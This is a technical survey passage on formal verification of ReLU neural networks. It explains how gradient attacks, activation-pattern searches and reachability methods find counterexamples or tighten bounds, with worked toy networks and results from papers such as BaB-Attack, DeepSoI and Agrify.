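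In the aircraft configuration, the verifier first splits the input box using quick bounds, then switches to tighter but slower ones after 20 seconds. PGD joins the splitting search only after 80 seconds. The same benchmark allowed an average of about 116 seconds per question in the 2026 competition, so PGD would join with less than a third of the time left. These settings make sense for a small network with five inputs, where splitting alone can settle many questions. For images with thousands of pixels, attacking first makes more sense because input splits achieve little and one good gradient run may end the search.

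By default, the initial step size is an eighth of each input's range, and it shrinks by 1% per step. At the hundredth step it is still about a twentieth of the range. The attack therefore explores widely, but it may step over a small group of counterexamples in the interior of the box. Counterexamples on the boundary are easier to hit, because PGD moves any point that lands outside the box back to the boundary.

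### Inputs suggested by the proof

Bound propagation also provides an input to try, the corner of the box where the linear lower bound a·x + d is lowest. The dual bound is the value of the linear bound at that corner. The corner is an allowed input, so a verifier can also run the real network there.

Testing the corner adds little more than one evaluation of the network, because the signs of the coefficients in *a* determine which corner to use. By comparison, the default PGD attack takes up to 100 steps from each of 64 starts, or up to 6,400 evaluations, each with a gradient. A verifier that processes thousands of subproblems at once can test one corner from each in a single batch.

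But the corner often violates nothing. If the requirement is true, no input violates it. If it is false, the corner may still be the wrong place to look, because the linear bound can be low where the margin is low or where the relaxation is inaccurate. A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, shows the second case. Let its margin be

f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.

The first neuron is always active, because its z value is at least 1. The second has a z value between −2 and 2, so its upper line is 0.5z + 1, and substituting gives f(x) ≥ −x₁ + 0.5x₂. This bound is lowest at the corner (1, −1), where it equals −1.5. The real margin there is 0.5, so the corner is not a counterexample. The real minimum is −0.5, at (1, 1).

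PGD can start from the suggested corner, which is how GEAR begins its search for good inputs. At (1, −1) the second neuron's z value is exactly zero, where the ReLU curve has a kink, and common software sets the slope there to zero. With that slope, the gradient directs PGD to lower x₂, which is already at its limit, so PGD stays where it is. If x₂ starts slightly higher, the neuron is active, the gradient points the other way, and PGD reaches the counterexample at (1, 1). It therefore makes sense to add a small random nudge to the starting point.

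The suggested inputs improve as the relaxation tightens. If the verifier fixes the second neuron as active, the margin is exactly 2 − 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the corner where it is lowest is the counterexample. Deeper in the search, the corner may violate the neuron phases fixed in the subproblem, but it is still an allowed input of the original problem, so a margin of zero or less there still refutes the requirement.

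Optimising the slopes α can make the corner less informative. For a box with centre c and half-widths rᵢ, the lowest value of the linear bound is

a·c + d − Σ rᵢ|aᵢ|.

Raising this value tends to produce small coefficients. In both earlier one-input networks, the best slope made the coefficient exactly zero, so the linear bound was constant and could not be used to choose between inputs.

### Attacks inside subproblems

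Li and colleagues repeat the attack during branch and bound because counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller region. In the two-input network, PGD fails from every starting point with x₁ + x₂ < 0, which is half of the box. After a split at x₁ = 0, the counterexamples are all in the right half, and PGD fails from only a quarter of that half. Li and colleagues say the same applies to training, where counterexamples from small regions can serve as additional data for a controller.

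The dual bounds ensure that no counterexample is missed. A subproblem that contains a counterexample can't have a positive dual bound, so a sound verifier never discards it. Attacking each subproblem with PGD doesn't provide this guarantee, because PGD can miss a counterexample in a small box as well as in a large one.

Attacks matter for finishing the search. Li and colleagues print a simplified version of input splitting that has no attack step, and it would keep splitting forever on a false requirement. Adding even a weak attack will usually let the search end. If the margin is negative at some input, it is also negative close by, so any input from a subproblem small enough to lie entirely in that neighbourhood is a counterexample. With many input dimensions, however, reaching such a small subproblem may take far too many splits.

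Running a full attack on every subproblem would be slow, because an attack needs many gradient computations and each takes about as long as one pass of bound propagation. Verifiers can limit the number of starts and steps, or attack only after the proof has stalled, as with the patience setting.

### Other designs

OVAL is an older branch-and-bound framework that did not enter the 2026 competition. It evaluates the inputs that minimise its lower bounds and also runs repeated attacks with momentum. A momentum attack steps along a running total of past gradients, in which older ones count for less, so it can get past a small bump where plain PGD would stop. Momentum would not help in the two-input network, because every gradient points in the same wrong direction throughout the half where PGD fails.

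NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, begins with simulations, which its developers describe as a guided search with a fixed number of samples. If the search finds no violation, NNV turns to reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every possible output, first coarsely and then more exactly. In the two-input network, about 3% of the box violates the requirement, so there is about a 4% chance that 100 uniformly random samples would all miss the violating region. In networks with thousands of inputs, random samples are usually much less likely to find a violation. n2v, the same group's newer Python tool, uses PGD.

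CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, narrows down where counterexamples could be by repeatedly computing an enclosure of the unsafe inputs. It represents sets as zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides. In the example, the linear bound f(x) ≥ −x₁ + 0.5x₂ means that a counterexample needs x₁ ≥ 0.5x₂. This is impossible if x₁ is below −0.5, so the verifier can cut off that quarter of the box. Recomputing the bound on the rest raises the lower limit on x₁ to about −0.06, and a random sample from what remains is almost twice as likely to be a counterexample as one from the original box. If the enclosure becomes empty, the requirement is proven, so the same calculation can be used for both attack and proof. Clip-and-Verify makes similar cuts for alpha-beta-CROWN.

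Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, runs a simple attack and a branch-and-bound proof in parallel, so neither has to go first. On all but very small networks, however, both used the graphics processor and probably slowed each other down. Agate came last in the competition, but Shriver attributes part of this to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so the ranking is weak evidence about the parallel design.

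SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, treats the network as a black box. It spreads its first samples evenly over the input set, selects the regions with the most extreme outputs, and refines them with a particle swarm. In the swarm, many candidate inputs move partly towards the best one found so far. SobolBox then searches around the resulting optima for violations.

### Why gradient attacks miss counterexamples

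A gradient describes only the linear piece of the network that contains the current input. In the two-input network, the second neuron is inactive wherever x₁ + x₂ < 0, so the gradient there omits the term that causes the violation. PGD lowers x₂ to −1, away from the counterexamples, which all have x₂ ≥ 0. It ends on the bottom edge, where the margin is 0.5 and no small step within the inactive region improves it.

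Flat regions, such as the one left of zero in the worked function, are a more extreme case. If all the neurons that could change the margin are inactive, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move. Ladner and colleagues list a traffic-sign benchmark whose networks are flat almost everywhere because they use the sign function, which jumps at zero and is constant on either side. An attacker of these networks therefore has to substitute a smooth approximation or search without gradients.

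PGD can get stuck in local minima even where the gradient is informative. More starts help if enough of them lead to a counterexample, but if only one start in a million does, 10,000 attempts will probably miss it. Failed attacks can be especially misleading on networks trained to resist them, because training against a particular attack may make that attack fail while other violations remain.

Results from stronger attacks suggest that attacks often miss counterexamples. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) compares a new attack with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, on 105 networks built to be robust. The new attack had a higher success rate on 95 of them, so AutoAttack missed at least one counterexample on each of those 95. The new attack also needed about 38 times fewer forward evaluations on average, which suggests that improving the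 search can help more than running it longer. A verifier can instead search over activation patterns, choosing the neurons' phases first and then looking for an input that produces them.

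## How can observed activation patterns fix the state of neurons?

Running a ReLU network on an input shows which neurons are active, so every evaluated input supplies an activation pattern to start from. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Fixing every neuron as active or inactive according to the pattern makes the network linear, so a linear program can find the lowest margin for that pattern, as in Sherlock's local search.

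### One linear program per pattern

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, write out the formulas. Under the pattern of an evaluated input x′, the weighted sum of each hidden neuron i is a linear function of the network's input, zᵢ = vᵢ·x + bᵢ. Its coefficients come from multiplying the layers' weight matrices with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero, which takes little more work than an ordinary run of the network. The margin is another such function, v·x + b. The linear program is then

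minimise v·x + b over x in C, subject to sᵢ(vᵢ·x + bᵢ) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron i,

where sᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active at x′ and −1 if it is inactive. The constraints keep every neuron in its observed phase. For a classifier, the attack solves one such program per wrong label and takes the lowest result.

The two-input network from the previous section has the margin f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1, with both inputs between −1 and 1. At the sample (0.5, 0), both neurons are active and the margin is positive, at 1. The linear program minimises 2 − 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and returns the counterexample (1, 1), with a margin of −0.5. At the sample (−0.5, 0), the second neuron is inactive, so the program minimises 2 + 1.5x₂ where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and returns 0.5. PGD stopped at the same value, but the linear program also proves that no input with this pattern has a lower margin.

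This network has only two activation patterns, so solving two linear programs answers the question. Larger networks usually have far too many patterns to try them all, so an attack has to select which ones to try.

Croce and Hein choose activation patterns at random. They look for the counterexample closest to a given image, which for Euclidean distance means solving a quadratic program on each polytope. Searching all the neighbouring polytopes can be impractical, because the best point usually lies where several sides meet, and the number of neighbours grows roughly exponentially with the number of those sides. The attack therefore draws random points around the best counterexamples so far and solves the program for each point's pattern. With the paper's settings, it draws at most 1,531 points per image. Large polytopes are more likely to contain one of these points, so the attack can easily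 miss a counterexample in a small one.

On two small MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, this attack matched the exact optimum for all 50 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient method then standard for finding small perturbations, found perturbations on average 3% and 7% larger than necessary, and about 45% larger in the worst case. Across 18 experiments, some on larger networks, Croce and Hein's attack did better than Carlini-Wagner in 17, by up to 9%.

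The first algorithm in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) solves a linear program for each sampled pattern. The second also searches the neighbourhood of each solution with a small integer program, which can compare many adjacent polytopes without listing them. Perakis and Tsiourvas also use the results to give an exact solver a good initial incumbent.

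### How BaB-Attack chooses phases

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, designed for cases where gradient attacks cannot find a counterexample and verifiers cannot prove that none exists. It combines samples from PGD, dual bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN, and integer programs in which most neurons are already fixed as active or inactive.

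The attack keeps a pool of up to M near-violations, which are allowed inputs with small positive margins. It first fills the pool using PGD from output-diversified starts. Later candidates come from PGD runs inside subproblems and from the integer programs. The attack keeps the candidates with the lowest margins, but only one per activation pattern, so that copies of one near-violation cannot fill the pool.

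For each neuron, BaB-Attack then measures how far the pool agrees on its phase. If neuron i is active at kᵢ of the M inputs, its agreement score is

c(i) = |kᵢ − M/2| / M + 0.5.

This score is the share of inputs in the pool at which the neuron is in its majority phase, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. In a pool of ten, a neuron active at 9 inputs scores |9 − 5|/10 + 0.5 = 0.9, and one active at 6 scores 0.6. A neuron active at only one input also scores 0.9, but its majority phase is inactive.

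**Diving** fixes every neuron whose score reaches a threshold C, using the phase the neuron has in most of the pool. With C = 0.9, it fixes the first neuron as active and leaves the second open. This assumes that a real counterexample will resemble the near-violations. If it does, the remaining problem is much smaller and still contains a counterexample. But a neuron can have the same phase across the whole pool because every attack got stuck in the same place. In the one-input function worked through earlier, the second neuron is inactive in every descent that stops on the flat stretch, and fixing it as inactive excludes the minimum at x = 1.

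**Large neighbourhood search** first fixes every neuron in the phase it has at one promising candidate, instead of using the majority phase. It then frees the neurons whose phase varies enough across the pool that 1 − c(i) reaches a second threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it frees the neuron that is active at 6 of 10 inputs, because 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The other neuron stays fixed in its phase at the candidate, even if the candidate is the one input where that neuron is inactive. An integer program then optimizes the input and the phases of the freed neurons together.

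In the two-input network, suppose the candidate lies on the bottom edge, where PGD gets stuck, and the second neuron is active for some points in the pool and inactive for others. Leaving that neuron free lets the integer program search both linear pieces, and the program returns the counterexample at (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues found that restarting PGD from such candidates did not help, since PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

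The paper's appendix sets the threshold C to 1.0 for diving and 0.0 for neighbourhood search. Diving then fixes only the neurons that are in the same phase for every input in the pool. Read literally, the second threshold frees every neuron, because 1 − c(i) is never below zero, so the small integer program would become the full one. The researchers probably meant to free every neuron that at least one input puts in a different phase from the rest. Diving and neighbourhood search would then fix the same neurons in the same phases and differ only in what else restricts the integer program.

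That extra restriction comes from a **beam search**, a search that keeps only a limited number of subproblems at each depth. The search splits on eight neurons at a time, which turns each subproblem into 2⁸ = 256 smaller ones, and alpha-beta-CROWN computes a dual bound Lⱼ for each. The search then draws the subproblems to continue with at random, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

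exp(−0.1·Lⱼ) if Lⱼ < 0, and zero otherwise.

The search drops every subproblem with a positive dual bound. It draws from the others at random, mildly favoring those with lower bounds. A subproblem with a bound of −10 is about two and a half times as likely to be drawn first as one with a bound of −1. Some randomness is useful because a very low bound may come from a loose relaxation rather than a counterexample.

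An ordinary verifier keeps all the subproblems it has not yet settled, which tends to produce a wide, shallow tree. The beam search drops most of them and goes eight levels deeper in each round. It can therefore reach promising combinations of phases quickly, but it cannot prove the requirement. Zhang and colleagues note that backtracking to the dropped subproblems would make the search complete, but would often take an infeasible amount of time and memory.

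Even ten rounds fix only 80 neurons, and a network may have thousands, so BaB-Attack passes selected subproblems to Gurobi before all phases are fixed. Each integer program includes the phases fixed by the beam search and by diving, and Gurobi solves for the rest. The beam search runs on a GPU while the neighbourhood searches run on CPU cores. Each program has a time limit of between 30 seconds and 6 minutes, depending on the network, and BaB-Attack returns any near-violation Gurobi finds to the pool.

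### What BaB-Attack found

Zhang and colleagues tested eight image classifiers, each on all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They first ran two versions of PGD, each with 500 random starts of 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack. They then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the images that survived these attacks. An image is "hard" if the network labels it correctly but neither the attacks nor the verifier could settle whether it is robust.

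The researchers compared BaB-Attack with Gurobi, giving each up to an hour per hard image. They ran Gurobi on the full integer program, which they strengthened with tight bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN on every neuron.

| Network | Hard images | Refuted by Gurobi | Average time | Refuted by BaB-Attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
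| CIFAR C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| CIFAR D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| CIFAR E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| CIFAR F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

BaB-Attack refuted at least as many images as Gurobi on every network, including 32 to Gurobi's 20 on MNIST B. But it refuted only 88 of the 3,200 hard images across the six networks, or fewer than 3%. The rest remained undecided, and nobody knows how many of them have a counterexample. On images where every attack failed, BaB-Attack reached lower margins than the earlier attacks on four networks, but those margins were still positive.

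The times are averages over solved images only, so they exclude runs that used the full hour without success. On MNIST B, the averages also cover different sets of images, 20 for Gurobi and 32 for BaB-Attack, so the 13-fold difference in average time is not a speedup on the same work. CIFAR C and D allow a somewhat fairer comparison because both methods refuted the same number of images. BaB-Attack took about an eighteenth of Gurobi's time on C and a ninth on D. However, these results cover only four images in all, and BaB-Attack also had a graphics processor.

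Six other attacks mostly failed on the same hard images. The best of them, Square, changes square patches of the image at random and uses no gradients. It refuted four images on MNIST A, three on MNIST B and none on CIFAR. A more computationally intensive version of AutoAttack refuted two in total. These results show that BaB-Attack finds counterexamples that other attacks miss, but they don't rank the attacks in general, because the hard images are those on which PGD and AutoAttack had already failed, and AutoAttack includes Square. Square also took about 12 seconds per image, while most of the others took less than one. Zhang and colleagues recommend running fast attacks first and using BaB-Attack on the cases that remain.

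An ablation, which switches parts of a method on and off, shows where the successes came from:

| Parts in use | MNIST A, of 20 | MNIST B, of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by dual bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

On MNIST B, neighbourhood search helped most, raising the guided beam search's successes from 6 to 31. Diving added four successes without neighbourhood search and one with it, and a difference of one could easily be chance. Dual bounds helped more on MNIST A, where they doubled the beam search's successes, but the 20 images there appear to be the ones that the full attack had already refuted.

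If the two thresholds work as suggested above, diving and neighbourhood search would fix the same neurons, but diving would also add the phases from the beam search. Diving's much lower count would then suggest that these extra phases often excluded the counterexamples, though the ablation didn't test this directly.

### Developments since 2022

Zhang and colleagues announced in their 2022 conference slides that BaB-Attack was part of alpha-beta-CROWN. Their counts of hard images date from that year. Two of their eight networks were benchmarks for integer programming in 2019, and by 2022 better verifiers had left no hard images on one and a single hard image on the other. Newer verifiers may also have settled some of the 616 images on MNIST B.

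Integer programs become slow on larger networks, even with many phases fixed. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) therefore uses only linear programs. Its method, Relax-and-Walk, resembles Sherlock's local search but replaces the random nudge with a short step in the direction of the last improvement. From the best point x¹ on the polytope of x⁰, it moves to x¹ + 0.01(x¹ − x⁰). This usually lands in a neighbouring polytope, where the method solves the next linear program. The walk stops when a program brings no improvement. If the step is too long, it may skip a small polytope, and if it is too short, rounding may leave the point on the boundary.

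A walk is still a local search, so its result depends on its starting point. The first starting point comes from a linear relaxation of the whole network. For each later one, the method picks a neuron, forces it into the opposite phase from the last relaxed solution, and solves the relaxation again. This moves the search away from phases that earlier samples share, whereas diving keeps the search among them. In the two-input network, forcing the second neuron to be active again leads straight to the counterexample.

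Tong and colleagues compared Relax-and-Walk with the integer programs of Perakis and Tsiourvas on 90 random networks, with an hour for each. On networks with 100 inputs and one layer of 500 neurons, Relax-and-Walk completed an average of 80 local searches, compared with 4.4 for the older method. Its best value was at least 1% better on 64% of the 90 networks and at least 1% worse on 12%. The two methods performed about equally well on networks with ten inputs, so Relax-and-Walk's advantage appears on larger networks.

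They also attacked 50 MNIST images on a classifier with two layers of 500 neurons, allowing pixel changes that added up to less than 5. In 10% of cases, Relax-and-Walk found a counterexample within an hour and Gurobi did not. Its best value was at least 1% better than Gurobi's for 68% of images and at least 1% worse for 30%. Unlike Gurobi, Relax-and-Walk computes no dual bound, so it cannot prove that a requirement holds. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, extends this work with gradient-based algorithms for large networks.

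### Sum of infeasibilities

A search can also try an activation pattern without imposing it as a constraint. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) does this with DeepSoI, a procedure built into the verifier Marabou. DeepSoI takes the linear relaxation of the network and adds the constraint that the requirement is violated. Any solution is then a counterexample in the relaxed network, and DeepSoI tries to remove the errors that the relaxation allows.

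For one neuron, the error is

min(output − z, output).

The first term is zero if the output is correct for the active phase, and the second is zero if it is correct for the inactive phase. In the first toy network, the relaxation allows a neuron with z = 1 to output 1.5, an error of 0.5. The sum of infeasibilities is the total error over all neurons. It is never negative, and if it is zero, the solution obeys the real network and is a true counterexample.

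The minimum in the formula makes the sum hard to optimise directly. DeepSoI therefore assigns each neuron a trial phase and uses only the matching term, so that a linear program can minimise the resulting linear objective. The trial phases enter only the objective, so the program always has a solution, even if no input could produce the pattern. If the objective's lowest value is above zero, DeepSoI flips one random neuron's trial phase and solves again. It always accepts a flip that lowers this value. To escape some local minima, it also accepts a flip that raises the value by Δ with probability exp(−10Δ), which is 37% for a rise of 0.1 and less than 1% for a rise of 0.5.

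After two rejected flips, DeepSoI stops searching the subproblem and Marabou splits it. Marabou uses the rejected flips to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the cost, then splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 990 questions about 11 networks, with one processor thread and an hour for each question. Marabou settled 463 without DeepSoI and 711 with it. Using the recorded effects to choose splits raised the total to 730. A full integer program in Gurobi settled 673. The advantage over ERAN, another verifier, was mainly on questions that have a counterexample.

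Allowing more attempts per subproblem also shortened some proofs. In a separate test, raising the limit from one rejection to four reduced the average number of subproblems from 12,948 to 5,586 in proofs that all settings completed. The researchers believe that the linear solver derived useful bounds during the extra attempts and reused them later. However, each subproblem took longer, and the average time was lowest with a limit of three.

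They also started from counterexamples that AutoAttack had found for 120 combinations of image and network, and used DeepSoI to look for smaller perturbations. It found one in 53% of cases, with an average reduction of 26%. DeepSoI has since replaced the older Reluplex procedure as Marabou's default in each subproblem (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Reluplex could cycle between the same trial values until a split interrupted it. Given unlimited time, DeepSoI would eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but there is no known bound on how long that would take. Marabou therefore still relies on splitting to be complete.

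### When samples prove something about a neuron

BaB-Attack uses observed phases only to guess where to look for counterexamples. A neuron that is active at every input in the pool may still be inactive at a counterexample nobody has found. If a restricted integer program has no solution with a margin of zero or less, then no counterexample has the fixed phases, but there may still be one elsewhere in C.

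Samples can, however, prove that a neuron has no fixed phase. If it is active at one allowed input and inactive at another, no valid calculation can fix it for the whole input set. The computed bounds alone can't show this, because loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. In the two-input network, the second neuron's z value is 2 at (1, 1) and −2 at (−1, −1), so it takes both phases. The proof applies only to a region that contains both inputs, and after a split the neuron may well have a fixed phase in each part.

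*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) makes networks smaller without changing what they compute. A neuron that is inactive for every allowed input can be removed, and one that is always active can be merged with others because it is linear. The method uses the fact that proving a neuron is always inactive or always active requires an argument about all inputs, while two samples, one where it is active and one where it is inactive, are enough to rule out both.

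Their algorithm records which phases each neuron has taken. An integer program then looks for an input that produces as many unrecorded phases as possible. If no input can produce any, every neuron with only one recorded phase always has that phase, and the algorithm has classified every neuron. For N neurons this takes at most N + 1 programs, because the first input leaves N phases unrecorded and each program except the last finds at least one of them. In practice the algorithm needs only one call to the solver, because it updates the record whenever the solver finds a new input.

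Most of the record can come from ordinary runs of the network. Serra and colleagues first evaluate the training images on a graphics processor, which takes a few seconds. This step alone made the method a median of 3.2 times faster on MNIST. During the search, they also run the real network on the input part of each relaxed solution. The whole algorithm was a median of 83 times faster on MNIST and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10 than an earlier method that examined neurons one by one.

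A verifier could use the same record to avoid spending time on tighter bounds for neurons whose state it can't fix. But the samples would have to come from the set of inputs it is checking. Serra and colleagues allow any image with valid pixel values, so they can use every training image. In a robustness question, the inputs are limited to a small box around one photograph, and most training images lie outside it.

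### Shrinking the input region

An attack can also help a verifier fix neurons by proof when the task is to find the smallest perturbation that changes a label. If an attack finds a counterexample at distance ε̂ from the original image, the closest counterexample can't be farther away than that, so the verifier only has to search the box of half-width ε̂. The limits on neurons are tighter over this smaller box, so the verifier can fix more of them. Here ε̂ serves as the incumbent's moving threshold, with distance as the quantity to minimise.

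*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Agrify, a tool built on this idea. Agrify runs PGD, computes bounds on each neuron over the resulting box, and gives Gurobi an integer program with one binary variable for each neuron that remains unstable.

For a neuron in the first layer, we can calculate how small the box must be to fix the neuron's phase. If its weighted sum is z₀ at the original input and its weights are wⱼ, its z value in a box of half-width ε ranges over z₀ ± ε·Σ|wⱼ|, so its phase is fixed if ε ≤ |z₀| / Σ|wⱼ|. In an example adapted from the paper, the original input is (−2, 0, 3) and PGD finds a counterexample at (−1, 0, 2.5), so ε̂ = 1. A neuron with weights (1, −2, −1) has z₀ = −5 and is inactive throughout any box with ε ≤ 1.25, so we need no on-off variable for it. A neuron with weights (1, 0, 1)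 has z₀ = 1 and its phase is fixed only if ε ≤ 0.5, so it stays unstable. In a box with ε = 2, both would be unstable.

The attack and the integer program must search for the same kind of violation. By default, Agrify searches only for a change to the label with the second-highest score. If PGD found a counterexample with another label, its distance would not bound the distance to the nearest input with the second label, and the smaller box could exclude that input. A "robust" result from a default run also rules out only a change to the second label.

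Zhu and colleagues compared Agrify with MIPVerify, an earler tool that also minimises the perturbation with an integer program. On four MNIST networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden neurons, Agrify was about 3 to 35 times faster. In the abstract, they claim a speedup of up to 69 times, but no pair of completed runs in the paper's tables differs by that much. Venus, a verifier that answers only the yes-or-no question, was faster than Agrify on three of the four networks.

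The attack probably doesn't explain the largest speedup, which came on a network trained to resist attacks, with perturbations of up to 15/255 per pixel. Agrify reported 94 of the 98 images there as robust. If those answers are right, the images had no counterexample inside the permitted box, so no attack could have given the verifier a smaller box. The time saved on them must have come from something else, such as a faster way to compute the neurons' limits or the decision to test a single wrong label. On the other three MNIST networks, most images had a counterexample in the box, and Agrify was about 3 to 7 times faster. The attack may explain some of that speedup, but the tools also computed the neurons' limits differently there, and Zhu and colleagues did not run Agrify without its attack.

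## What do sampled trajectories add when the network controls a system?

A controller network acts many times during one run. At each step it reads the state of a physical system, such as a drone's position and speed, and chooses an action. The physical system, which engineers call the plant, then moves to a new state. If π is the controller and p the plant's update rule, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, π(xₜ)) = g(xₜ).

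After T steps the state is g(g(…g(x₀)…)), with g applied T times, so it depends only on the starting state x₀. A verifier can therefore treat the whole run as one long network in which copies of the controller alternate with copies of the plant. Dutta and colleagues built most of Sherlock's larger test networks this way.

To turn a safety requirement into a margin, let h(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. The margin of a run is then

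f(x₀) = lowest h(xₜ) over all steps t.

Simulating one trajectory, the sequence of states that follows from one starting state, evaluates f once and gives a primal bound. PGD can search for bad starting states by passing the gradient back through every step. The unrolled function has only one input per state variable, which favours splitting on inputs, but its neuron count grows with the number of steps. A controller with 100 hidden neurons that runs for 20 steps becomes a network with 2,000 hidden neurons.

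### Inner and outer estimates

Engineers often want to know more than the sign of a margin. They compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system can occupy at a given time, and check that none touches the unsafe region. Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so verifiers compute a box guaranteed to contain each one. Each side of the box comes from a separate optimisation problem, such as finding the highest speed at step 5 over all starting states.

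Simulations estimate the same limits from the inside. If the starting states form a box and the system is continuous, every value between the lowest and the highest sampled one is also reachable. For each variable, therefore,

proven lower limit ≤ true minimum ≤ lowest sample ≤ highest sample ≤ true maximum ≤ proven upper limit.

The system x′ = x − ReLU(x) leaves negative states unchanged and sends positive ones to zero. If the starting states lie between −1 and 1, the true range is therefore −1 to 0 after one step and stays there.

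The simplest way to bound it is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each term and then combines the ranges. Here x lies between −1 and 1 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −2 and 1. The lower limit pairs x = −1 with ReLU(x) = 1, although no single x gives both. Applying the same calculation to the range −2 to 1 repeats this error and gives −3 to 1 for the next step.

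| Steps | True range | Range of two trajectories | Interval bounds | Gap at lower end | Gap at upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | −3 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | −11 to 1 | 10 | 1 |

One trajectory starts at −1 and stays there, and the other starts at 1 and drops to 0 in the first step, so together they reach both ends of the true range. They show no drift, although the interval bounds alone might suggest that the system drifts downwards. The gap at the lower end grows by exactly 1 per step, which suggests that the bounds add an error at each step.

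Splitting the starting range at zero and using linear bounds removes the error. On the left half the neuron is inactive, so x′ = x and the range is −1 to 0. On the right half it is active, so x′ = x − x = 0. The proven range for both halves together is therefore −1 to 0, which equals the sampled range. In the second step the state never exceeds zero, so the neuron is always inactive and the range stays exact.

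The split would not be enough with interval arithmetic, because on the right half it subtracts one range of 0 to 1 from another and gets −1 to 1. Linear bounds keep x as a symbol, so the two terms cancel. In a system this small, linear bounds can work even without the split. The upper line for the neuron gives x′ ≥ 0.5x − 0.5 ≥ −1, and the lower line with slope α = 1 gives x′ ≤ 0. With α = 0, however, the upper limit on x′ is 1, and the verifier needs the split.

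In a larger system nobody knows the true range, but comparing samples with bounds at each step still helps. If the two agree closely until step 6 and diverge from there, refinement should start at step 6. The gap may also be due to the samples, since a few hundred trajectories can miss a rare extreme, so it makes sense to run PGD on the bound that looks loose before splitting further. A sample outside the proven range means that the verifier or the simulator has a bug. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales in the 2026 competition, makes this comparison automatically.

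### Step by step or all at once

Li and colleagues compute reachable sets one step at a time. They bound g over the starting box, use the resulting box as the next starting box, and repeat. Each step needs only one copy of the controller, but every new box includes states that the system cannot reach, and the next step starts from those states too. Control theorists call this growth the wrapping effect.

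Bounding boxes can become too loose even without a neural network. Suppose each step rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees, and the starting states fill a rectangle from −2 to 2 in the first number and −1 to 1 in the second. After one step the rectangle is tilted, and the smallest upright box around it runs from −2.12 to 2.12 in both numbers. Rotating that box and enclosing it again gives −3 to 3 in both. But two steps make a quarter turn, so the true ranges are −1 to 1 and −2 to 2. Trajectories from the rectangle's four corners reach all of these limits, which shows that the final box extends 2 too far at each end of the first range and 1 too far at each end of the second.

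Bounding both steps together removes the gap, because the composed function is an exact quarter turn, bound propagation loses nothing on linear functions, and no intermediate box adds error. Bounding the whole run at once therefore helps most when the error comes from discarding the dependencies between state variables.

Unrolling helps less when the error comes from the neurons, because the linear bounds must pass through every copy of the controller and the plant, and each unstable neuron adds slack. Each neuron's limits also require a separate backward pass, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A verifier can mix the two approaches by unrolling a few steps at a time, or it can compute a box with each approach and keep the tighter limit for each variable.

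In a step-by-step analysis, an evaluated point gives a primal bound for the whole run only if it lies on a trajectory that begins in the original starting set. The upright box after one rotation, for example, has a corner at (2.12, 2.12), and one more rotation takes that corner to (0, 3). The evaluation of g is correct, but no permitted starting state leads to the corner. If states above 2.5 in the second number were unsafe, (0, 3) could be mistaken for a counterexample.

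### Bounds from evaluated points

The methods so far compute samples and proofs separately, but Lipschitz bounds allow both to come from the same evaluations. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. One evaluation therefore bounds the function's values at all nearby points.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, build a branch-and-bound method on this fact. For each box they evaluate the objective J at the centre c, which gives the primal bound J(c), and subtract the largest possible change to get the dual bound:

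J(c) − L·D/2,

where D is the length of the box's diagonal. They split the longest side of the boxes with the lowest dual bounds, and stop when the gap falls below a tolerance ε. The constant L comes from a convex optimisation problem called LipSDP, which yields a proven upper limit on it. One value of L serves every smaller box as well, so after that a new box needs little more than one run of the network.

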